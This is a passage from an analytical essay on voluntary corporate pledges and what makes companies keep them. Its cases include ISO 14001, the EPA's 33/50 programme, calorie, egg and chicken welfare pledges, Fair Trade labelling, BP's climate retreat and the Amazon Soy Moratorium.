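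Potoski and Prakash's study has a similar weakness. They looked at 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified under ISO 14001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each plant as out of compliance with clean-air rules. They estimated that joining ISO 14001 reduced this time by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. In the raw figures, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from statistical adjustments, above all the correction for differences between plants that chose to join and those that didn't, which rests on assumptions that are hard to test.

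Regulators also decided which plants were out of compliance, and the regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of the standard. One called it the "gold standard" of its kind, but said very few of his colleagues would give certified plants an automatic pass.

Later research on ISO 14001 has not settled the matter. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with environmental management systems and 50 without. It found no significant difference between the two groups' rates of improvement in any of six environmental areas. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the standard's effect varies between countries and types of pollution, and warned that the usual corrections for selection may not be enough. ISO 14001 probably helps some plants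 that want to improve, but there is little evidence that its auditors make reluctant plants improve.

### Cigarettes and methane

In 1964, a few months after the US Surgeon General's report linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies announced a voluntary advertising code. It barred advertising aimed at people under 21 and required models to be at least 25 and look it. The companies appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce the code, with the power to fine them up to $100,000. Meyner's office did not last, and later versions of the code left enforcement to the companies.

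In the late 1980s R.J. Reynolds began to advertise Camel cigarettes in the United States with a cartoon camel. The company denied that it was aiming at children, and the self-policed advertising code left that judgment to the company. In 1991 Paul Fischer and other outside researchers reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that 91 percent of the six-year-olds they tested could match the camel to a picture of a cigarette, about as many as could match Mickey Mouse to the Disney Channel. The study couldn't prove what the company intended, but it gave critics evidence beyond their own impressions of the advertisements. Reynolds dropped the camel in 1997, under pressure from lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission.

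Methane emissions are easier to check because methane is a measurable gas that escapes into the open air. At the UN climate summit in Dubai in December 2023, about 50 oil and gas companies promised to bring methane emissions from their production close to zero by 2030, which in practice means losing no more than about 0.2 percent of the gas. Companies have traditionally estimated their losses by counting valves, tanks and compressors and multiplying each count by an average leak rate. These averages tend to miss the rare, very large leaks, such as a flare that has gone out and is venting raw gas.

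An aircraft can measure the methane in the air beneath it, and analysts can combine that with the wind speed to calculate how fast the gas is escaping. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, flew such surveys in 2023 over regions that produce most of the country's onshore oil and gas. It put the losses at about 1.6 percent of the gas produced, roughly four times the government's official estimate and eight times the 0.2 percent in the industry's pledge.

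These surveys don't show that any company broke its promise, because the pledge isn't due until 2030 and the figure covers every operator in a region, including many that never signed. To test a single company, somebody has to trace the plumes to particular sites and match the sites to their owners. Satellites can do this for the largest leaks but miss many of the small ones. Still, unlike audits of management systems, these measurements give outsiders an independent figure to compare with a company's report.

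### Matching the check to the promise

A paid auditor who inspects procedures may be enough to check a pledge about procedures, such as training staff or running an emergency plan. Certification probably made Responsible Care members more likely to have the systems they said they had. For a pledge about an outcome, the useful check is a measurement of that outcome by someone the company doesn't choose or pay, with the result published under the company's name. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against relying on management audits, because it comes from a few cases where measurement exposed a gap between the pledge and the outcome, not from a controlled comparison.

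Outside auditors also need a standard to measure against. Responsible Care never set a limit on pollution, so even an auditor who measured every chimney could not have declared a member in breach of the pollution code. The plants' yearly releases were on the public register throughout, so anyone could see if a plant was getting dirtier, but they could not show that it had broken a promise.

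## What keeping the pledge costs

Pledges that cost companies little are the easiest to keep, but they are also the least likely to change what companies do. Even a pledge with a numerical target may change little, because the target can be close to what the company was already on course to achieve, as the German cement makers' target apparently was.

Researchers can estimate what the signers would have done without the pledge by looking at companies that didn't sign, but those companies may differ from the signers in other ways. They can also extend the signers' own trend from earlier years, but that trend might have changed even without the pledge. Using both methods is safer, and for two well-known American pledges it makes a large apparent success look much smaller.

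### Seventeen toxic chemicals

The 33/50 programme was easy to join. From 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited about 7,500 companies and encouraged them to choose their own targets and deadlines. Companies faced no consequences for refusing, or for joining and later dropping out. Members got publicity and certificates. Coglianese and Nash cite a review that attributed the high sign-up to how easy it was to join. Efforts to continue the programme failed when the agency tried to add entry conditions.

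The EPA (1999) reported in its final record of the programme that companies' releases of the 17 chemicals, including waste they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994. That met the 50 percent goal a year early. Of the 1,294 companies that joined, 779 had made promises that the agency could check against 1988 figures, and 593 of those (76 percent) kept them. They had promised to cut 316 million pounds and cut 492 million. The other 186 had promised to cut 52 percent of their 1988 releases, only slightly more than the 47 percent promised by the companies that kept their promises. They cut just 14 percent, all of it before the programme started in 1991.

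The 1988 baseline let members count cuts they had already made. Members cut 597 million pounds between 1988 and 1995, and about a third of that (191 million) had happened by 1990. A legal ban explains some of the rest. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Those two account for 27 percent of the total fall between 1990 and 1995, though the other 15 chemicals also met the 50 percent goal. *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that not all the reductions could be credited to the programme.

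After 1990, members cut their releases by 55 percent and non-members by 36 percent. But members had also been cutting faster before the programme began. The table extends each group's yearly rate of decline from 1988 to 1990 out to 1995 and compares the result with what happened.

| Releases, in millions of pounds | Members | Non-members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 935 | 562 |
| 1990 | 743 | 522 |
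| 1995, if the earlier rate had continued | 420 | 434 |
| 1995, actual | 338 | 335 |
| Actual compared with trend | 20 percent lower | 23 percent lower |

Both groups beat their earlier trend, non-members by slightly more. A two-year trend is unreliable, so this rough calculation is inconclusive, but it does show that the whole gap between the groups could come from the kind of company that joined.

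The economists Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna tested this more carefully in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007), a study of manufacturers that the EPA had invited in 1991. They concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 was a trend independent of the programme. According to Coglianese and Nash, Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began, which suggests that members joined to claim credit for them.

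Vidovic and Khanna's second study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), tested what a pledge does when nobody rewards or punishes the signer. The EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants had made a commitment, so a plant that signed up separately earned no extra publicity. The study compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not, all belonging to 197 listed companies that had joined.

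The researchers estimated how likely each plant was to sign, based on features such as its size and its share of the company's releases. They used that likelihood in place of the plant's actual decision, so that a manager's private plans to clean up would not distort the result, and controlled for each plant's releases the year before. In the raw figures, the plants that signed cut their releases by 46.3 percent between 1991 and 1995, and the others cut theirs by 42.8 percent. After the corrections, the researchers found no statistically significant link between signing and cutting releases.

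The test is weakened because the comparison plants also belonged to companies that had promised cuts. If head office pressed all its plants to clean up, the comparison could have missed the programme's effect. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012; Madhu Khanna, a different economist) also used plant-level data, but their comparison included plants whose companies never joined. They found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

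An earlier study that Coglianese and Nash describe attributed cuts of about 28 percent to the programme in its first three years. Another found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once the researcher excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals. The programme may well have led some companies to make cuts sooner, but its effect was probably far smaller than the 55 percent fall between 1988 and 1995, and it may have been zero.

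Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by another 11 percent in the year after the programme ended, while releases of other listed chemicals barely changed. The EPA presented this as a success, but the continued decline could also have come from a trend independent of the programme.

### A trillion calories

In 2009, 16 large food and drink makers formed the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation to help reduce obesity. They promised that together they would sell 1 trillion fewer calories in the United States in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. The pledge was a strong example of the first two of the six features, because it had a number, a baseline and a date, and a health charity paid university researchers to check it independently.

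*The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng, Slining and Popkin, 2014) found that the companies sold about 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a fall of 10.6 percent and more than six times the 1 trillion they had pledged to cut. Those figures imply that they sold about 60 trillion calories in 2007, so the pledge asked them to cut less than 2 percent in five years. Shared among all Americans, 1 trillion calories a year is about 9 calories per person a day, or roughly a tenth of an apple.

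Daily calories sold per person fell by 78 for the signers' brands and by only 11 for other national brands, which still makes the pledge look effective. But in a companion paper, Ng and Popkin (2014) extended the comparison back to 2000, using records of what households with children bought. Calories from packaged food had been falling since well before the pledge. The researchers estimated how far calories would have fallen if the earlier trends had continued, allowing for the recession, food prices and changes in the population.

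Calories from the signers' brands fell by less than expected, while calories from other brands and supermarkets' own labels fell by more. If the signers' earlier trend had continued, households with children would have bought 42 fewer calories per person per day from them in 2012 than they did.

Taken literally, this means the pledge made things worse. More likely, the pledge did nothing and the earlier decline was running out, since companies and shoppers tend to make the easiest changes first. The study also covers only households with children. Even so, the pledge gets no credit for the 6.4 trillion under either reading.

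The Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's Marketplace Pledge*, the evaluators' own summary, describes the same pattern at Walmart, the largest American food retailer. In 2011 Walmart announced a plan to make its customers' food purchases healthier. The purchases became healthier, but no faster than expected from the earlier trend. Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, reviewed 17 studies of seven such schemes in four countries. They found mixed evidence that the schemes led people to buy fewer calories, and they list failure to add anything to what was already happening as one of the shortcomings.

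### Eggs and chickens

Animal-welfare groups have asked food companies for two pledges that differ much more in cost. The first is to buy only cage-free eggs. The second, the Better Chicken Commitment, dates from 2017 and covers chickens raised for meat. According to *KFC, Nando’s, Wagamama and Burger King drop pledge to improve*, its six points include a switch to slower-growing breeds and a limit of 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre of barn, compared with the UK standard of 39.

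Polanco (2026) reported in *Tactics In Practice* that by 2 February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of the cage-free pledges due before 2026, but only 6 percent of the Better Chicken pledges. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the Better Chicken pledges were not due until the end of 2026.

The usual figure for eggs is higher, but it covers only pledges due by 2024 and leaves out the many due in 2025 (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Both rates also count companies rather than hens, which overstates progress if the biggest egg buyers are the ones falling behind, as a commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out. The American supermarket chain Kroger, a very large buyer, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

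The egg and chicken pledges raise producers' costs per unit by similar amounts. *Effects of Housing System on the Costs of Commercial Egg Production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015) compared hen houses on a commercial American farm and found that eggs from a cage-free aviary cost about 36 percent more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages. *The Cost and Market Impacts of Slow-Growth Broilers* (Lusk, Thompson and Weimer, 2019) estimated that slower-growing chicken breeds cost 11 to 25 percent more per pound. In 2024 ADAS, a consultancy working for the European poultry industry, which had an interest in a high figure, estimated that meeting the full European version of the chicken commitment adds 37.5 percent to the cost per kilogram.

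The cost also depends on how much of each product a company buys. Suppose a restaurant chain spends $1 million a year on eggs and $40 million on chicken, and its suppliers pass on all their extra costs. Cage-free eggs would cost it another $360,000 a year. Slower-growing chicken, at 18 percent extra, would cost it another $7.2 million, 20 times as much. C in the rule of thumb is very large for a chain like KFC, which sells mainly chicken.

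The chicken pledge is also harder to phase in. A slower-growing bird eats more feed and stays in the barn longer, and those costs recur with every flock. A restaurant that wants only wings or breasts also needs its supplier to find someone who will pay extra for the rest of the bird.

In February 2026, eight British restaurant businesses with 18 brands between them left the Better Chicken Commitment. Poultry World's *UK* lists KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes, Wingstop and Wagamama among the brands. The companies set up their own group, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which allows fast-growing breeds, according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*.

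*18 major hospitality brands step back from Better Chicken Commitment* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the companies no longer thought the commitment was the right framework for improving welfare. They also cited supply problems and the environmental effect of slower-growing birds, according to Food Ingredients First's *“Frankenchickens” resurrected*. The environmental argument has some basis, since ADAS estimated that emissions per kilogram of meat would rise by about 24 percent. But the pledge had required slower-growing breeds from the start, and the companies left in the year it fell due. *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, by the campaign group The Humane League UK, says that 110 commitments affecting Britain remain.

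Companies have retreated on eggs too, mostly where cage-free eggs are hard to buy. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release based on the companies' own reports, compares the same pledge at the same companies in different regions:

| Company | Cage-free in the West | Cage-free in Asia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IHG (hotels meeting the pledge, 2025) | 99.2 percent, United States | 0 percent, Greater China |
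| Marriott (egg spending at hotels it manages, 2025) | 90.8 percent, United States | 59.1 percent, Greater China |
| Unilever (eggs bought) | 100 percent, Europe and North America | 7 percent, Asia and Oceania (2023) |

Each row compares the same promise by the same company, so the differences within a row can't be explained by some companies taking promises more seriously than others. The remaining differences include cost and supply, but Western companies also face more campaigners and, in some places, laws against cages.

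Unilever has said it will end its commitment to use 100 percent cage-free eggs worldwide. In its September 2026 policy, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and says it will watch "availability and affordability" elsewhere. The caterer Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing.

American food manufacturers have a better record. The Humane League (2026) found that most had followed through, including PepsiCo, Hershey and Campbell's, although some had removed their policies or stopped reporting. Ohlemeier (2026) names Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that fell short. Eggs are a minor ingredient for many of these companies, which fits the idea that the size of the bill matters more than the percentage.

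### Chicken without antibiotics

The cost of keeping a pledge can also change after a company signs it. In 2014 the American fast-food chain Chick-fil-A promised to serve only chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever" within five years, and it reached that standard in 2019. Tyson Foods, the largest American chicken producer, moved its Tyson-branded chicken to the same standard in 2017. Federal rules that took effect that year stopped farmers from using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster, but the two companies' standard went much further.

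The strict standard rules out even ionophores, drugs that control coccidiosis, a common parasitic disease of the chicken gut. American regulators class ionophores as antibiotics, but European regulators don't, and doctors don't give them to people. Farmers who give them up rely on vaccines, cleaner barns and more space, and tend to lose more birds and use more feed. If a flock falls ill and the farmer treats it, the producer can no longer sell it under the label and loses any price premium.

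Tyson dropped the standard in 2023 and Chick-fil-A followed in the spring of 2024. Both switched to "no antibiotics important to human medicine", which allows ionophores. Tyson said scientific research supported the change. Chick-fil-A said it wanted to maintain its supply of high-quality chicken.

Neither company said that the old standard had become too expensive, but feed prices had risen steeply after 2020, so each bird lost to disease cost more. Tyson's chicken business lost money in 2023, and the company closed several plants. Tyson's decision to change its standard probably also made chicken that met the old one scarcer for buyers such as Chick-fil-A.

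Chick-fil-A kept its pledge under the strict definition of follow-through, because it met the standard it had announced by the date it had set. But it never said how long it would maintain that standard. If a pledge has a deadline but no duration, the company can relax its standard as soon as the deadline passes without breaking the pledge.

Both companies gave up only part of their pledges. They still rule out the drugs that doctors need, and preventing resistance to those drugs was the main public-health reason for the pledges. The part they dropped was costly on the farm and did less for patients. It may still have some value, since some researchers worry that genes for ionophore resistance can travel between bacteria together with genes for resistance to medical drugs.

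Perdue Farms, another large producer, kept "no antibiotics ever" when Tyson dropped it. Perdue had begun removing antibiotics in the early 2000s and spent more than a decade changing its hatcheries, feed and barns, so by 2023 the same promise probably cost Perdue less than it cost Tyson.

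## What customers and investors reward

An expensive pledge can survive if somebody pays the company for keeping it. Perdue, for instance, sells its antibiotic-free chicken under a label that shoppers can look for. This payment is M, the market reward, in the rule of thumb. M is easy to overestimate because companies also get rewards just for making promises.

### Paid for promising or for keeping

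M leaves out the praise a company gets for announcing a pledge, because the company gets that praise even if it doesn't follow through. Jiang and colleagues found that companies gained more favourable media coverage and better environmental scores when they announced emissions targets for 2020, and lost almost nothing when they missed them.

A reward for announcing a pledge encourages follow-through only if the company loses the reward after a breach. If a rating agency raised a company's score for a pledge and cut it by the same amount after a breach, the loss would become part of R, the damage to reputation. Product labels reward follow-through more directly, because the seller earns the reward on each packet sold and loses it along with the right to use the label.

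### Ten percent more coffee

Surveys suggest that shoppers will pay substantially more for ethical products. In a 2006 survey, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said a dollar or more. Survey respondents don't have to spend the money, but *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested what shoppers do with their own.

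The Fair Trade scheme guarantees farmers a minimum price, bans forced and child labour on their farms, and sends inspectors to check. Researchers worked with 26 stores of a grocery chain in New England in 2008 and 2009. They studied the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast and a cheaper blend, which customers scooped from bins.

The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose one in each pair to display a Fair Trade label on these bins for four weeks. The other store displayed a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name, in case any new label attracted buyers. Then the stores swapped labels. The coffee and its price stayed the same throughout.

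A Fair Trade label raised sales of two coffees by about 10 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers added $1 to the price per pound and told shoppers the extra money supported Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Effect of the label on sales | Effect of the $1 rise on sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French Roast | $11.99 | Up about 8 percent | Roughly none |
| Blend | $10.99 | Up about 13 percent | Down about 30 percent |

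Buyers of the blend seem to have moved to the only other coffee at $10.99. Buyers of the French Roast stayed, even though sales data from earlier promotions suggest that a price change of that size would normally shift sales by about a third. The French Roast estimate is imprecise, and a fall in sales of about a tenth would also fit the data.

A 10 percent rise in sales covers only a modest compliance cost. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each pound of coffee and sells 100 pounds a week without the label, for a total of $400. If it sells 110 pounds with the label, it can spend up to 36 cents more per pound on beans without earning less. The Fair Trade premium was about 20 cents a pound over the market price, so the label would increase the shop's earnings.

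But some of the extra sales came from neighbouring bins. Sales of a darker French Roast fell by about 9 percent, and total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6 percent, which could be due to chance. If half of the 10 extra pounds replaced other coffee with the same margin, the most the shop can afford drops to 18 cents, and the shop loses money on the label.

Hainmueller and Hiscox ran a similar test with the clothing company Gap in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labour standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 percent and had no discernible effect on sales of cheaper items. In both experiments, the reward came mainly from customers who were already paying more.

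Neither the shoppers nor the shop could tell from the coffee's taste how the farmer had treated workers. Economists call this a credence attribute, a quality that buyers can't check even after using the product. The reward therefore depends on the inspectors behind the label, or at least on shoppers' belief in them. Hainmueller and colleagues did not design their tests to separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of that belief, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reward would survive if the inspections were lax.

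### Whether the money reaches the farm

Even when shoppers pay extra, the money may not reach the producers who pay to meet the standard. Blackman and Rivera (2010), in *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, found 37 studies of whether certification helps farms, tourism businesses or the environment around them. Of these, 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those 14 found benefits.

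*Producer-Level Benefits of Sustainability Certification* (Blackman and Rivera, 2011), a later version of the review that also covered fish and forest products, found 46 studies. To count as credible, a study had to estimate what would have happened to the certified producers without the certificate. Eleven were credible, and four of those showed benefits. Only two of the 11 measured environmental effects, both at American ski resorts, and neither found an improvement. In one of the coffee studies, certified farmers sold more coffee at better prices, but their families' health and education were no better.

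Blackman and Rivera warn of a selection effect here too, because a farm that already meets the standard can collect the premium without changing anything.

The reward is also unreliable. *Is voluntary certification of tropical agricultural commodities achieving sustainability goals* (DeFries, Fanzo and colleagues, 2017) reports that 40 percent of the world's coffee met some sustainability standard in 2012, but producers sold only 12 percent as certified. They sold the other 28 percent as ordinary coffee because there weren't enough buyers for certified coffee. If a premium of 20 cents a pound applied to only 12 pounds in every 40, farmers would earn an average premium of 6 cents for each pound they grew to the standard.

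DeFries and colleagues are somewhat more positive about the results of certification than Blackman and Rivera are. Across 347 outcomes in 16 papers, certified farms did better than comparable farms on 34 percent, no differently on 58 percent and worse on 8 percent. The researchers concluded that certification is more than greenwashing but no cure for low incomes. Twenty of their 24 cases were about coffee, so the figures are weak evidence about other crops.

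### BP and its shareholders

In August 2020 the oil company BP said it expected its oil and gas output to fall from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019 to about 1.5 million in 2030, a cut of 40 percent. It planned to raise low-carbon investment tenfold, to around $5 billion a year, according to BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), a filing for American investors. Oil companies publish their output, so a breach would be obvious.

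Shareholders seemed to approve. In May 2022, 88.5 percent of votes cast supported BP's net zero report, according to BP's *AGM 2022 poll results* (2022). But voting for the report cost shareholders nothing, and the pledge was becoming more expensive. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, so BP now gave up more profit for every barrel it left in the ground.

In February 2023, BP reported a record profit for 2022 and shrank its planned cut in oil and gas output from 40 to 25 percent. Its shares gained around 17 percent within days, according to OE Digital's *Change to BP Climate Goal a Concern for Emissions-focused Investors*. The profit and a higher dividend announced the same day must account for part of the gain. One unnamed investor attributed the rise to "the net present value of not transitioning".

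Other investors objected. Half of BP's ten largest institutional investors belonged to Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses companies to cut emissions. A fund manager who helped lead the coalition's talks with BP complained that shareholders had backed the original target only nine months earlier. But BP's management also faced a share price that lagged its rivals'. Irish Examiner's *BP posts record profit but infuriates climate activists* reported that BP's shares had stayed roughly flat since Bernard Looney became chief executive in 2020, while Shell's had gained 17 percent and those of Exxon, which had never promised to shrink its output, had gained nearly 80 percent.

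By October 2024, Energy Live News was reporting that BP had decided to drop the target altogether. The outlet linked the 2023 retreat to pressure from investors who cared more about short-term profits. Elliott Investment Management, an activist fund that buys stakes in companies to change how they are run, probably sped up or hardened BP's decision, though it is often credited with the final push. News of its stake of about 5 percent came out only in February 2025, after BP had already made the decision.

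On 26 February 2025, BP said it would aim to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.36 million in 2024, according to Hart Energy. It also cut its planned spending on renewable energy by more than $5 billion a year. Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* (2025) reported that BP's shares were down 1.4 percent that morning, though the company had also signalled a smaller share buyback, which investors dislike.

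Some shareholders tried to punish BP by voting against its chair, Helge Lund, in April 2025, when 24.3 percent of votes cast opposed his re-election (BP, 2025, *Response to Resolution 3 Voting Result at 2025 Annual General Meeting*). One of them, KBI Global Investors, wrote on a website of PRI, a network of responsible investors, that it voted this way because BP had gone from leader to laggard on carbon. A year later, shareholders refused to let BP scrap its existing climate disclosure duties (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). A resolution asking BP to justify its oil and gas spending received 25.9 percent support, according to Quartz (2026).

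None of these votes brought the target back. Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, inherited the oil-first strategy and promised an update in December, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). BP's weak share price had other causes too, including heavy debt. Still, the market probably penalized BP for keeping this pledge, and making a breach easy to detect doesn't help when the people watching prefer a breach.

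### Antibiotics in reserve

In January 2016, 85 drug, biotechnology and diagnostics companies from 18 countries signed a declaration on drug-resistant infections at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Skordai's *Industry calls for more public funding to tackle drug resistance* lists Pfizer, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline among them. Their promises included investing in research that meets global public health needs, according to CSRwire. This promise set no amount or deadline, so a company could cut its research sharply and still claim to be keeping the promise.

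The signers complained that antibiotics are often valued at less than their benefit to society, and they called for governments to pay for a "sustainable and predictable market", National Geographic reported. Careful use of a new antibiotic reduces what its maker earns. Doctors hold the drug back for infections that nothing else can treat, because bacteria become resistant to widely used drugs, and patients who do get it take it for a week or two. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018, sold less than $1 million worth of it that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

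Several large companies left the field soon after the declaration. AstraZeneca agreed in 2016 to sell most of its antibiotics business to Pfizer. In 2018 Sanofi handed its infectious-disease research unit to the German company Evotec, and Novartis ended its antibacterial research, saying it would concentrate on areas where it was better placed. Novartis kept making older antibiotics through its generics arm, Sandoz, which it owned until 2023.

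The number of projects against drug-resistant infections at large research-based companies fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026, Euronews (2026) reported from a study by the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit. These figures cover the companies that the foundation assesses, some of which may never have signed the declaration, and nobody knows how many projects there would have been without it. Some firms have stayed in the field, and the foundation's *Thin pipeline, high stakes* (2026) lists seven innovative medicines in late-stage development, from GSK, Otsuka, Shionogi and four smaller companies.

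England's health service is trying to supply the missing reward for developing antibiotics. Since 2022 it has paid Shionogi and Pfizer a fixed yearly fee for one antibiotic each, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. England buys only a small share of the world's medicines, so its fees alone can't make a new antibiotic profitable.

### When buyers can hold a company to its word

Market rewards can lead a company to keep its pledge when buyers can see whether it complies, care whether it does, and can take their money elsewhere if it doesn't.

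| Pledge | Can buyers see compliance? | Do they care? | Can they go elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair Trade coffee | Yes, if they trust the label | Some do, enough to pay a dollar more | Yes, to the next bin |
| BP's output cut | Yes, in the published figures | A minority of shareholders | Yes, but so can those who want more oil |
| New antibiotics | Barely, since the pledge set no amount | Yes, but hospitals pay by the dose | Hardly, because few companies make them |

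The same pledge can be more visible to some customers than to others. A shopper can read "cage-free" on an egg carton, but a hotel guest can't see which eggs went into the cake.

Customers' and investors' freedom to go elsewhere can also work against a pledge. People who drank the coffee blend left when Fair Trade cost them a dollar more, and BP's investors could move to Exxon. A company's gain from keeping a pledge is the business it would lose by breaking it, minus the business it loses by keeping it. Approval polls don't measure this gain, because most people who approve of a pledge would stay either way.

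## How many competitors are bound

BP's investors could move to Exxon, which had made no such pledge. If a pledge binds every rival, a company loses no sales by keeping it, so the (1 − k)S in the rule of thumb falls to zero. But each company still has a reason to let the others do the work.

### Two companies and one pledge

Suppose Company A, the invented drinks company, has one rival, Company B, and each must decide whether to cut its virgin plastic. Cutting costs a company $10 million a year. Each company that cuts also improves the image of bottled drinks, which is worth $6 million a year to each company, whether or not it cuts. If only one company cuts, it has to charge more, and $4 million a year in profit moves to its rival. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year, compared with neither company cutting.

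| | B cuts | B doesn't cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cuts | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 8, B gains 10 |
| A doesn't cut | A gains 10, B loses 8 | No change |

If B cuts, A gains $10 million a year by not cutting and only $2 million by cutting. If B doesn't cut, A loses $8 million a year by cutting and nothing by not cutting. A does better by not cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither company cuts, though each would be $2 million a year better off if both did.

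Even if no customers switched, A would still gain more by letting B cut alone (6) than by joining in (2). A benefits from B's cuts whether or not it makes its own, so that benefit doesn't count towards M, the market reward for keeping the pledge.

### Starting only when enough companies have joined

The companies can add a clause so that the pledge takes effect only once both have signed. Either company can then sign without giving anything up until the other signs too.

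| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signs | A gains 2, B gains 2 | No change |
| A doesn't sign | No change | No change |

If the pledge takes effect only when both companies sign, A can no longer collect $10 million by staying out, because B then does nothing either. Signing can't hurt A, and it earns A $2 million a year if B signs too. Many international treaties have a clause like this, especially environmental ones where the temptation to free-ride is strong (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009, *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*). Some AI companies' safety policies instead let the company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them.

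The clause gets companies to sign, but they still have to keep the promise. Once both have started cutting, A could quietly stop and gain $10 million a year instead of $2 million. If B noticed after a year and stopped as well, A would have given up $2 million a year for a single gain of $10 million. By Klein and Leffler's method, at 5 percent interest, $2 million a year is worth $40 million today and the single gain about $9.5 million, so A keeps cutting. If B took five years to notice, A's five gains would be worth about $43 million, and A would earn more by breaking the pledge. The clause therefore works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

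In a larger industry, companies also have to decide how many signatures are enough for a pledge to take effect. If a pledge among ten companies starts with the eighth signature, two can stay out and still benefit, and every company would like to be one of the two. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, a 2015 study, tested this in economic experiments where players voted on the threshold. The threshold was highly effective when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, players often blocked profitable agreements, perhaps because they resented paying for free-riders. Company managers might be less inclined to give up a profit out of resentment than players in an experiment about treaties.

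In *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, Brau and Carraro (2010) modelled companies that can avoid a measure such as a carbon tax by cutting emissions together. If outsiders benefit as much as signers, no company signs unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. If signers benefit more, companies sign only when a minimum number of participants is required, and then usually all of them do. Dawson and Segerson are more optimistic about partial coverage in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. In their model, the whole industry faces a tax if it misses its goal, and some companies sign and cut enough to meet the goal for everyone.

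### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Nearly full coverage is easier to reach when a few companies buy most of an industry's output. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. They bought about 90 percent of the region's soy, according to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The traders at first intended the pact to be temporary and extended it a year or two at a time until 2016, when the parties agreed to continue it indefinitely.

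The industry, campaign groups and government agencies built a shared system that used satellites and aircraft to spot soy on newly cleared land. Traders had to stop buying from any farm in breach, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists every year, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. The original rule covered land cleared after July 2006. The traders later weakened the pledge by moving the date to July 2008, which excused farmers who had cleared forest in between.

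In the two years before the pact, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, even though soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares, according to *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015). Farmers planted on old cattle pasture instead. Rausch and colleagues estimate the additional effect at 1.8 million hectares of forest saved in the first ten years, a 35 percent reduction in deforestation in the areas at risk from soy.

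The government also tightened its enforcement in those years, so the traders' pact can't explain all of the fall from 30 percent to 1 percent. Some of the clearing may also have moved to areas the pact didn't cover, such as the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, where 11 to 23 percent of new soy fields replaced native vegetation each year from 2007 to 2013. Rausch and colleagues consider the pact the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever, even allowing for such shifts.

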